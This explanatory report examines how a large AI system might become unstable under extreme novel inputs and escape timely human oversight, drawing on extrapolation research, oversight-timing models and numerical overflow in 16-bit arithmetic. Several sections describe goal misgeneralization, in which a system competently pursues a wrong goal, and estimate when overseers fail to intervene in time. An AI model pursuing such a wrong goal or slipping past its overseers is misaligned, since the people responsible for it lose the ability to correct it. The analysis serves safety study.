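# Loss of human oversight when a large AI system becomes unstable under extreme novel inputs

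## What does it mean for an AI system to become unstable and for people to lose oversight of it?

Loss of oversight through instability is a hypothetical accident involving a large AI system, such as a language model behind a chatbot or software agent. The system would receive an input very unlike its training data, which researchers call an out-of-distribution input. This would push the system's internal state, meaning everything the running system holds that shapes its next output, out of its usual range, and the system would start to behave erratically. The people responsible for it would then fail to notice, understand or stop what was happening before it caused harm.

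Each link can fail to follow from the one before. A strange input may leave the internal state quite ordinary, either because the system copes or because it processes the input like something familiar and gives a fluent wrong answer. A disturbed internal state may never show in the output. Erratic output is often easy to live with: a chatbot that prints gibberish annoys its user, who closes the window. And people with a slow process in front of them and a working off switch can handle a good deal of erratic behaviour. The probability that a novel input leads all the way to the accident is therefore a product:

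P(accident | novel input) = P(unstable | novel input) × P(erratic | unstable, novel input) × P(people too late | erratic, unstable, novel input)

If each factor were one in ten, the product would be one in a thousand. But the last factor is hard to estimate from everyday incidents, because an input that is new to the system is probably new to its overseers too.

### How a language model computes

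A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, commonly tens or hundreds of thousands of entries long. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, in a large model a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then travels through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes a correction and adds the correction on:

new vector = old vector + correction

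Because layers add to this running vector rather than replace it, a bad value from one layer stays in the sum unless a later layer happens to cancel it.

Most current language models are transformers, a design whose layers have two parts. One part works on each token's vector separately. The other, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. For the token at hand the model computes a "query" vector, and for that token and each earlier one a "key" and a "value". It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, roughly a measure of how relevant that token is. A function called softmax converts the scores z₁, z₂, … into weights:

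softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The attention part then outputs the weighted average of the values. The exponential makes the weights sensitive to large gaps between scores, so a token that scores 10 points above another gets about 22,000 times its weight.

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax again to turn the scores into probabilities. The surrounding program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one, then appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token.

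Softmax turns any finite scores into valid probabilities, so a model still produces a next token when its input is nonsense. A model can learn to write that it does not understand, but it generates that sentence the same way, as a series of likely tokens. Each chosen token becomes part of the next input, so a poor choice stays in the input for the rest of the run.

### Where the state lives

"The state of the model" can refer to several things that last for very different lengths of time. In the table, a request is a single call to the model, such as one turn of a chat.

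| Place | What it holds | Does it last beyond one request? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers fixed by training | Yes, for every user, until the developer changes them |
| Activations | The numbers computed afresh as each token passes through the layers | No |
| Cached context | Keys and values of earlier tokens, saved to avoid recomputing them | Sometimes, if the operator keeps them for reuse |
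| Recurrent memory | A running summary of fixed size, found in some designs but not in a plain transformer | Usually not; a new text normally starts from a blank summary |
| An agent's notes | Files, summaries and database entries that the agent writes for later use | Yes, until someone edits or deletes them |

These differences determine what a restart can repair. Restarting wipes the activations and can wipe the cache, but if the application sends the same conversation again, the model rebuilds much the same cache. Notes survive the restart, and the model reads them again as new input. An agent (a model that a program runs in a loop with access to tools) can therefore carry a disturbance from Monday to Thursday even though none of Monday's activations remain.

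An AI system destabilises when its internal state leaves the range it occupied in training or testing and does not return on its own. A burst of unusual activations that fades after three tokens does not count as destabilisation, and neither does a false answer from a system whose internal state stayed within that range. In practice nobody can chart the full range of the billions of numbers that make up the internal state, so engineers have to pick a few quantities to watch. A system may look stable on one of these and unstable on another.

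### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable computers distinguish between the cause of a breakdown, the damage inside the machine, and what the user experiences. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls these the fault, the error and the failure. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

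In an invented example, a furniture shop runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds and keeps a note on each customer. Training has left a fault in the model's weights that makes it read runs of digits in very long pastes as order numbers. The fault is dormant because no customer has pasted anything that long. Then a man asking about a lamp pastes in forty pages of a garbled spreadsheet, and the agent writes in his file that he has 212 undelivered orders. This note is an error, but the shop loses nothing unless he comes back. The error leads to a failure when he returns on Thursday and the agent reads its note and issues 212 refunds.

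The paste could also be called an external fault. But according to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault can do harm only through an internal weakness, so the search for causes should not stop at the odd customer.

Many errors never become failures. Sometimes a safeguard catches the error, for example when a refund tool looks up every order number before it pays. Sometimes redundancy that nobody planned, which most systems have, prevents the failure. The system may also never use the damaged piece of state, or may overwrite it in time. This is the engineering reason to doubt that a disturbed internal state will lead to erratic behaviour. However, undetected errors, called latent errors, can accumulate while the service appears to work normally.

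Failures can also spread between components. When one component delivers a wrong result, that result is an external fault for the component that receives it, and the sequence starts again there. The shop's payment system, for example, receives 212 well-formed instructions from an authorised source and has no basis for rejecting them. Avižienis and colleagues add that most of the development faults remaining in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning that they appear only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests and are hard to reproduce. Their paper predates language-model agents by well over a decade, but faults seem likely to be even harder to reproduce in an agent that has a long history and draws its tokens at random.

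The note about 212 orders is an error, but not a destabilisation. Its text is ordinary, and the agent's state on Thursday may look like its state on any other day. It would count as destabilisation if the agent instead began to open a new refund for each one the bank rejected, and its record filled up with hundreds of half-finished transactions unlike anything in testing. A failure can also be partial and leave the most needed services running, and engineering for graceful degradation starts from this possibility.

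### Oversight as four steps with deadlines

Human oversight is the ability of responsible people to notice, understand, decide and intervene before harm is done. Work in separate fields supports this four-part division. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, written for the US nuclear regulator, Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020) split an operator's response into detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, with coordination between teams as a fifth function. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) similarly requires that the people in charge of high-risk systems be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, decide to disregard or override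 it, and interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state, one in which it can remain without causing unacceptable harm.

Counting back from the time of the harm gives the deadline for each step. Suppose the shop's refunds leave for the bank at 18:00 and the first absurd one appears at 17:20. Working out what has happened takes fifteen minutes, getting a manager's approval to block the batch takes ten, and blocking it takes five, so somebody must notice the problem by 17:30. A clerk who notices it at 17:40 doesn't have time for all three steps, unless the shop has a rule that lets her block the batch first and diagnose the problem afterwards.

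Xing and colleagues treat the same comparison statistically. Time available and time required both vary, so they compute the chance that the second exceeds the first. If both follow a normal distribution, with means μ and standard deviations σ, that chance is

P = 1 − Φ[(μ_available − μ_required) / √(σ²_available + σ²_required)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In their worked example operators have 30 minutes on average (standard deviation 3) and need 20 (standard deviation 2), and the chance of being too late is about 0.27 percent. The margin disappears quickly. With 25 minutes available and the spreads unchanged, the same formula gives about 8 percent, and with 20 minutes it gives even odds.

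People can still make the wrong decision when they have enough time, and Xing and colleagues calculate the probability of this separately. Their estimate starts from how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. When an AI system behaves erratically after an unprecedented input, at least the first factor looks unfavorable, and probably all three. The error rates come from human-performance studies and operational databases in other settings, so the method can be applied to AI more safely than the numbers can.

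The steps also assume that the overseer can intervene effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for this: causal power over the system or its effects, knowledge of when and how to act, enough self-control to carry out the action, and the intention to reduce the risk. Causal power is easy to misjudge. For example, if the clerk shuts down the agent at 17:50, the refunds already in the queue still go out at 18:00.

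Whether people have oversight therefore always depends on the particular harm. The shop may keep oversight of refunds, which wait for hours, but may never have had it for chat replies, which reach the customer within seconds. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing real-time overseers, who can stop a single output, from developers, who look for drift across many tasks, and compliance staff, who enforce legal and contractual duties. A reviewer who reads last week's logs is too late to stop the messages in them but can prevent many similar ones.

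### An unstable system and a competent one with the wrong goal

An AI system can fail to do what its overseers intend without becoming unstable. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that when they moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent still steered skilfully past the obstacles, and its play was as orderly as before.

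*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for an agent, trained by reward, that keeps its capabilities in unfamiliar conditions but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the term to any kind of learning and adds the requirement that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting while its behaviour fits some other goal. If the system lacks that capability, the paper classes the case as a capability failure. An unstable system is normally a capability failure because it can no longer perform its task, whatever goal it was pursuing.

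According to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, competent pursuit of a wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. The two failures also need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that rates those results. Better predictions make the system less clumsy in new situations, but if the ratings are skewed, they also make it better at achieving the wrong results. A restart may rescue a system whose activations have gone wrong, but it doesn't change a goal that training put into the weights.

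Repetition gives some indication of which problem one has. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run a model many times on the same task and divide its error into a part that repeats (bias) and a part that changes from one attempt to the next (variance):

error = bias² + variance

Incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. Wrong goals should show up as bias, while a failure that comes from variance often goes away on a fresh attempt. Whether bias or variance dominates in long runs is an empirical question. Incoherence is an imperfect test for instability in both directions. Even a perfectly stable model's answers vary because the program draws tokens at random, and an input that reliably upsets the internal state could produce the same breakdown every time, which would add little variance.

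Outside the laboratory the two are even harder to separate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) cites an image classifier that had learned to call skin tumours malignant when a ruler appeared in the picture. It may have competently pursued the wrong target or just been bad at recognising cancer, and its outputs alone do not show which. The furniture shop's staff could learn a little more by deleting the note and putting Thursday's question to the agent again several times. If the refunds stop, the stored error was causing them. If they continue, the cause is elsewhere, perhaps in the weights, and the staff still do not know whether the agent cannot read an order book or has learned to please anybody who complains.

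## What does a network do with an input far from its training data?

Deployed models routinely receive inputs that differ from their training data, usually without dramatic effects. Whether a very unusual input is likely to destabilise a network depends on how the input differs and on what the network computes when no training example resembles it.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. If p(x) is how often an input x turns up, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer to it, then a covariate shift is one in which p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker,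 but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. Such shifts can come from the surroundings (more fog than the designers expected), from faults (a worn camera mounting that starts to vibrate), or from training data that left out situations too dangerous or expensive to record.

In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Suppose the furniture shop cuts its return period from thirty days to fourteen. The correct answer to "Can I send back a lamp after three weeks?" changes from yes to no, and the shop's agent will get it wrong even though the question looks just as it did in training. The accident this report discusses would start from the other kind of shift, an extreme covariate shift.

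Hodge and colleagues also distinguish the conditions engineers designed a system for from those the model has learned to handle. For a road-sign detector built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the design conditions. A rare European sign lies inside them, but the detector may miss it because very few training images showed one. A fully self-driving car's design conditions cover the whole real world. A general chatbot is in a similar position because its users may type anything.

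### Why "out of distribution" is hard to define for a language model

A photograph of a cat is clearly out of distribution for a network that has only sorted dogs into breeds. For a model trained on much of the internet, nobody has an equally clear test. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of twenty tokens, so almost any message of a few sentences is new to the model. Models handle most such messages without trouble, so new wording alone can't be the test. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs as blurred by training on such broad data. The situation may also be unfamiliar even when the text is familiar. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a language model can face a shift in its goals or in how people interact with it, and it can look robust merely because a benchmark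 resembles its pretraining data.

Researchers work around the problem in different ways. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on stories free of typos, so that any typo is sure to be new to it. For models that read both images and text, *OODBench* (2026) estimates how much of the content in its unusual test images appears in open training corpora. It concludes with 95 percent confidence that the overlap is at most 5 percent for at least nine in ten open-source models. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses much milder changes. One is a passage of 128 words, when earlier passages had 10 to 64. Another adds a distracting fifth option, "The correct answer is A", to a mathematics question whose right answer is D.

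All of these count as out of distribution under some definition, but none closely resembles an extreme input such as forty pages of garbled spreadsheet. A finding about "out-of-distribution inputs" therefore applies to extremely novel inputs only if the experiment included some.

### Confidence that grows with distance

The best-known argument that networks misbehave far from their training data concerns image classifiers. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If the rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, the whole network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula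 in each. If the input were a single number, the network's graph would be a chain of straight segments, with the segment at each end continuing forever.

The proof follows an input outward from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that has left one can't enter it again. There are finitely many of them, so the line must eventually reach a region that it never leaves. From there on, the raw score for each class k (its logit) is a linear function of distance:

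fₖ(αx) = α·sₖ + aₖ

Here α is the factor by which the input x has been scaled up, sₖ is the slope for that class and aₖ is a constant. Apart from the constants, the gap between the top two logits grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns the gap into confidence. With two classes,

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

A gap of 2 between the two logits gives 88 percent confidence. At ten times the distance, the gap is 20 and the confidence is 99.9999998 percent, although the network has no more evidence for its answer. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only moves the problem to more distant inputs. If the engineer divides by four, an input four times as far away has the original gap.

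The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two classes have identical slopes in the outer region and inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments therefore matter as much as the proof. They trained networks on four standard image collections and recorded the average probability that each network gave to its top class.

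| Training images | Confidence on its own test images | On noise | On noise adjusted to raise confidence | Median scaling of random noise needed for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 1.5 times |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 28.1 times |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 8.1 times |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% | 9.9 times |

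The networks were less confident on plain noise than on real test images, but still far too confident given that noise contains no object to classify. The same was true of unrelated photographs. The CIFAR-10 network, for example, averaged 80 percent confidence on images of house numbers. Confidence came close to 100 percent when the researchers adjusted the noise to raise it or scaled the noise up. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled-up noise back into the valid pixel range, normally trained networks still had more than 95 percent confidence on between 98.7 and 99.9 percent of the resulting images.

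As a remedy, they also trained the networks to spread their probability evenly over all classes on noise and on the worst inputs near it. This raised the median scaling factor from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ for handwritten digits but left it at 9.9 for the 100-class network.

A network that predicts a quantity has no softmax to keep its output between 0 and 1, so the prediction itself can grow without limit. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing. A network with GELU, a smoother unit used in many transformers, also diverged from the target on both sides. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. But the same kind of network can extrapolate almost perfectly when the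 true rule is made of straight pieces and the training data cover every bend, as with the absolute value of x.

Normalisation removes much of this growth. A layer norm subtracts the average from a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one layer norm anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded, however distant the input. Their proof is for infinitely wide networks that have finished training, but small real networks behaved similarly. In one test, they trained networks on small proteins and had them predict a structural measurement of larger ones. Networks with a layer norm explained about 50 percent of the variation among the larger proteins, compared with 31 percent for networks without one,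 although all the networks did about equally well on small proteins. Ziomek and colleagues point out that a bounded prediction can still be wrong.

Transformers normalise their activations repeatedly, and a language model takes its input vectors from a lookup table, so a user can't make it extremely confident by sending a token scaled to ten times its normal size. The model can still be overconfident, because a gap of 20 between its top two logits is enough to make it almost certain of its prediction.

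### Predictions that drift towards a constant

A later set of experiments found almost the opposite tendency. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed that as inputs became stranger, the predictions of many networks became more alike and approached one fixed answer. That answer was close to the best one available to somebody who knows the training labels but can't see the input. They call it the optimal constant solution:

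f* = the constant f that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

where y₁ to y_N are the training labels and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a classifier, f* gives each class the share it had in the training data. For a network trained to minimise squared error, it is the average label.

Kang and colleagues trained models on eight datasets and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data. Some of the differences were artificial, such as noise added to CIFAR-10 pictures or blur added to faces whose age the model had to estimate. Others were natural. Models trained on photographs were tested on sketches and other artistic renditions, a model for skin lesions was tested on patients from other countries, and models for animals or objects were tested on new subtypes of the same classes. The image models were convolutional networks, and the model for the one text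 dataset, Amazon reviews by unfamiliar customers, was a small transformer called DistilBERT. To measure how unusual the new inputs were, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell them from the training inputs. The easier this was, the closer the main model's predictions were to the constant, and the trend held for three loss functions. Some models predicted an error margin along with a number, and their margins widened on unusual inputs, so the outputs were not just getting smaller.

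The evidence for text is thin. The Amazon reviews were the only text dataset, and the researchers included only misclassified reviews in the unfamiliar set because they wanted a stronger shift. Networks often have low confidence in their wrong answers, so this choice may have exaggerated the drift.

Their explanation starts from the formula for a layer, which multiplies its incoming features φ by weights W and adds a fixed bias b:

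output = σ(Wφ + b)

where σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. Training tunes the weights to a limited set of directions, the ones that matter for the training inputs. A strange input produces features that point partly in other directions, so Wφ comes out smaller. The next layer receives a weakened signal and weakens it further. By the end the biases largely determine the output, and they don't depend on the input at all. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage on rotated digits, noisy objects and sketches. They also calculated what the later layers would produce from a signal of zero, and found something close to the optimal constant solution.

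A toy classifier shows how a network can fall back on the proportions in its training data. Suppose 70 percent of its training pictures were cats and 30 percent dogs, and that its biases alone reproduce these shares, which requires the "cat" logit to exceed the "dog" logit by 0.85. A clear picture of a dog adds −5 to this gap, bringing it to −4.15, and the network gives "dog" 98 percent. If the picture is so odd that its features shrink to a tenth of their size, it adds only −0.5. The gap is then 0.35, and the network gives "cat" 59 percent. With no signal from the features, it would give "cat" 70 percent for any picture.

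Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Adversarial digits, altered on purpose to fool the classifier, produced larger features than normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The second exception was impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over a picture at random. As the noise increased, the age model estimated higher ages, whereas blur had moved its estimates towards the constant. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They say they can't yet predict when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

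Where it does occur, designers can turn it to advantage by making the constant answer a cautious one. Kang and colleagues gave a model ten classes to choose from and the option to abstain, with a reward of +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained it to predict the reward of each choice. Averaged over the training data, naming any one class earns

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

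so a model that has lost its signal predicts about −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and it abstains. In tests on four image datasets, models of this type abstained more as the inputs grew stranger. Standard classifiers almost never did, and they earned much less on the strangest inputs. The researchers do not claim to have the best method for abstaining, only that the training objective determines what the model falls back on. That can also go badly. If the furniture shop trained a refund classifier on records with 90 percent approvals, the constant answer would be "approve", and the classifier would tend to approve whatever it couldn't read.

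### Two meanings of "far"

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the inputs differed from the training data in different ways. Hein and colleagues kept increasing the numbers in an input, while Kang and colleagues mostly kept them in the normal range and changed the content of the picture. The results in the table above fit both findings, since confidence fell on plain noise and unrelated photographs and rose to near-certainty on scaled noise.

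The network's behaviour also depends on its architecture. Rocha and colleagues expect runaway values from networks that predict an unbounded quantity from a few input numbers without normalisation, and drift towards a constant where the input has very many dimensions and normalisation or a softmax limits the values. Ziomek and colleagues add that in very high dimensions most pairs of training inputs are almost at right angles, so the conditions under which their theory guarantees runaway growth are unlikely to hold. On these criteria, a language model looks more like the networks that drift. Deliberately optimised inputs are the main exception, because an attacker can search for features that the weights amplify.

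Both behaviours produce steady errors rather than erratic ones. Along one of Hein's straight lines, a classifier eventually settles on one class and repeats it with growing confidence. A network that drifts towards the constant gives increasingly similar answers to different inputs. Rocha and colleagues consider the drift more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible middling value raises less suspicion than an obviously extreme one.

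### What this says about models that write or act

A language model learns a separate distribution of continuations for each context, so any answer it falls back on must depend on the kind of prompt. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects the idea that such models regress to "the average of the internet". Bland output usually reflects product choices such as cautious sampling settings.

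Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found a fallback of this type in Llama 2 7B, a small model by today's standards. Finetuning is the later stage of training on selected questions and answers. If it includes questions about facts the model didn't learn in pretraining, the model can't learn to answer them properly, but it can still reduce its error by learning what answers to such questions look like. In one experiment, the correct answers to the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions used in finetuning were split evenly between B and C. On new questions, the more unfamiliar the topic, the closer the finetuned model came to giving B and C half the probability each, whatever the right answer was.

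With trivia questions, the researchers could choose the model's fallback response. A model trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" gave that answer more often as the questions got harder for it. A control model, trained on just as many "I don't know" answers assigned to questions at random, gave that answer about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar topics. Training by reward worked similarly. A right answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. The model guessed when abstaining also scored −3 and abstained when it scored 0.

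These were ordinary-looking questions about obscure facts. Kang and colleagues distinguish them from prompts entirely outside the finetuning data, where they say models tend to give nonsensical responses. Their experiments don't cover prompts of this second kind, which are closer to a garbled forty-page paste.

More recent work on language models leaves the same gap. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the drop in performance on shifted data varies with the model's size, the amount of training and the task, and that a better score on familiar data doesn't guarantee a better one on shifted data. Researchers usually measure drops in accuracy and errors in stated confidence. These measures can show that a model is wrong, but a model that picks the wrong letter in a multiple-choice test and one that fills the page with a repeated symbol both score zero. A study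 of erratic behaviour would have to distinguish between them.

The classifiers in the older experiments also answered only once, whereas an agent's output changes what it reads next, so it can end up in situations that nobody planned to test. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the question of when pretrained features help or hurt under distribution shift as unsettled, especially in interactive use, where the data depend on the model's own behaviour. A steady fallback in a single answer is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave two hundred steps into a task.

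Erratic output, the first step in the feared sequence, therefore does not follow from extreme novelty alone, even when the network's internal state is visibly unusual. In the experiments on drifting predictions, the features shrank well below their normal size and the answers became less varied. Rating this step as more probable requires a further reason, such as an input that someone has optimised, a feature that excites the network as impulse noise did, or a long run in which small errors can build on each other. Without such a reason, a very strange input is more likely to produce an orderly wrong answer, and people have to notice that it is wrong.

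## Can the numbers inside a running model overflow?

Discussions of this accident sometimes mention "parameter overflow". An overflow occurs when a computed value exceeds the largest number its format can hold. A model's parameters are its weights, which don't change while the model is in use, so the numbers that can overflow are the activations.

A weight can overflow only when engineers convert the model to a narrower number format before deployment. Such conversions have caused accidents elsewhere, including the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, but in a language model the damage is usually easy to find. Most weights are used for every input, so the first test prompt would go wrong. But a few inputs use weights that others don't, such as the lookup-table entry for a rare token. An overflow there could have no effect until somebody typed that token.

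### Range and precision in 16 bits

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, several bits give the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and the rest give its significant digits. If the total number of bits is fixed, a wider range means less precision.

| Format | Exponent bits | Significant bits | Largest value | Next number after 1 |
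|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 8 | 24 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 5 | 11 | 65,504 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 8 | 8 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 |

(The significant bits include a leading 1 that the formats leave out because it is nearly always there.)

Multiplying 300 by 300 shows the difference between the two 16-bit formats. The answer, 90,000, is too large for FP16, which records it as infinity. BF16 can store numbers that large, but it rounds this one to 90,112. FP16 is more precise with smaller numbers. It stores 257 exactly, while BF16 rounds it to 256.

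Operators accept these limits because 16-bit numbers take half the memory of 32-bit ones and modern chips process them much faster. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (Zhu, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that BF16 matrix multiplication is 14.8 times as fast on Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. Many operators choose BF16, in which overflow is unlikely because an activation would have to reach about 3.4 × 10³⁸. FP16 has a limit low enough that operators need to consider overflow.

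### From infinity to NaN

A calculation can still give a usable result when one of its values is infinite. Dividing 1 by infinity, for example, gives 0, which is often close enough to the right answer. But infinity minus infinity, infinity divided by infinity and zero times infinity have no defined result, so the computer returns NaN, short for "not a number". Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN.

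Overflow is an obvious risk in softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into weights. In FP16, exp(z) overflows once z is above about 11.09, the natural logarithm of 65,504. Suppose attention gives three tokens scores of 12, 11 and 10. The exponentials are about 162,755, 59,874 and 22,026. The first is too large and becomes infinity, so the total is also infinity. Dividing each exponential by the total then gives NaN for the first token and 0 for the other two.

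Programmers avoid this by subtracting the largest score, m, before taking exponentials:

softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ − m) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − m)

This divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, exp(m), so the result stays the same. The scores become 0, −1 and −2, their exponentials become 1, 0.37 and 0.14, and the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. No exponential can now exceed 1. The subtraction also helps keep the total from overflowing. Without it, the total can overflow even when each exponential fits, as happens in FP16 with two scores of 11.

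Subtracting the maximum input before taking exponentials is an old and widespread precaution. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) analyses the rounding errors of this shifted calculation and confirms that it avoids overflow. According to *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018), all the major deep-learning frameworks were already using it. *Microscaling Floating Point Formats for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that many exponentials will overflow in the newer eight-bit formats, which have an even smaller range. The warning is reasonable for plain exponentials but harder to reconcile with the algorithm printed beside it, which subtracts the maximum first.

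The subtraction doesn't help if a score is already infinite. If multiplying a query by a key overflows, m is infinity, and the program computes infinity minus infinity for that token. The result is NaN, which makes the total NaN and therefore every weight NaN.

The attention part then outputs a vector of NaNs, which the layer adds to the running vector, and all later layers compute with the result. Every token in the vocabulary ends up with a score of NaN, so the program can't identify the most likely one. Depending on how the programmer wrote the surrounding code, it may stop with an error message or return an arbitrary token. If the cache contains keys and values with NaNs, later tokens that read them will fail too.

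This would be a clear case of destabilisation, and it would last until somebody cleared the cache. It is also one of the easiest to detect, because a program can check for NaN and infinity before it shows the user anything. Such checks are a standard part of fail-safe design.

### Large activations and the Apple Neural Engine

Activations in current models appear to stay well below the FP16 limit. Zhu and colleagues found that the largest absolute values in five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters stayed below 1,024, about a sixty-fourth of the FP16 maximum. Most of the arithmetic inside each operation also takes place in FP32, which has a much larger range. The chip adds up the products of a matrix multiplication in FP32 and converts the total to 16 bits only when it stores the result, so intermediate sums can exceed the FP16 limit without overflowing.

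Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have reported FP16 overflows. Extreme values tend to appear in the same few positions of the activation vector, typically 0.1 to 1 percent of them, which makes them fairly easy to treat. If one position regularly reaches 80,000, engineers can divide it by 100 and multiply the weights applied to it by 100. The stored value is then 800, and the result is unchanged.

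The benchmark in this study used medical, legal and financial questions, so its largest activation, 1,024, is weak evidence of what would happen if someone pasted in forty pages of garbled spreadsheet. That input would have to raise the largest activations about 64-fold to overflow FP16, which repeated normalisation makes difficult, though not impossible.

Kumaresan (2026) describes an actual overflow in the paper on *Orion*, a system for running and training language models on the Apple Neural Engine, a processor in Apple's phones and computers that calculates in FP16. An earlier project had tried to train a small model of 110 million parameters on this processor, but whenever training resumed from a saved copy, the loss turned to NaN at the second step. Kumaresan traced this to three bugs. One was an overflow, in which large activations became infinite and passed through softmax into the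 loss as NaN. The other two were that training used outdated weights after a restart and that weight files were corrupted.

To prevent overflow, Kumaresan clamped the activations to between −65,504 and 65,504 before softmax and normalisation. With all three bugs fixed, the model trained for 1,000 steps without a NaN. Because Kumaresan applied the fixes together, the result doesn't show how much of the trouble came from overflow alone.

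Clamping leaves normal activations untouched but gives wrong values for the ones it changes. Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 70,000 and 90,000. Softmax should give practically all the weight to the second. After clamping, both scores are 65,504 and each token gets half the weight. The model continues with a plausible-looking average, and a check for NaN doesn't detect the error. This may be a good tradeoff in training, where one bad step matters little, but it is less clearly good for a deployed agent, because an error message might be safer than a confident answer based on the wrong token.

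The Apple case also arose during training, when weights change and the program computes gradients as well as activations. The same chip did not have this problem in ordinary use. Kumaresan ran GPT-2, a small, older language model, on the Neural Engine and on the computer's main processor, and both produced the same 64 tokens from the same prompt.

### Rounding changes answers far more often

BF16 makes overflow unlikely by giving up precision, and the lost precision causes trouble in everyday use. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of addition can change a BF16 result, using 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1 as an example. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 0.0016 + 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again after rounding.

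A model's operator normally has no control over this order. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel and combine the results. How they split a sum depends on the type of chip, the number of chips sharing the model and the batch size (the number of requests the server processes together). The arithmetic for the same question can therefore differ slightly between busy and quiet hours.

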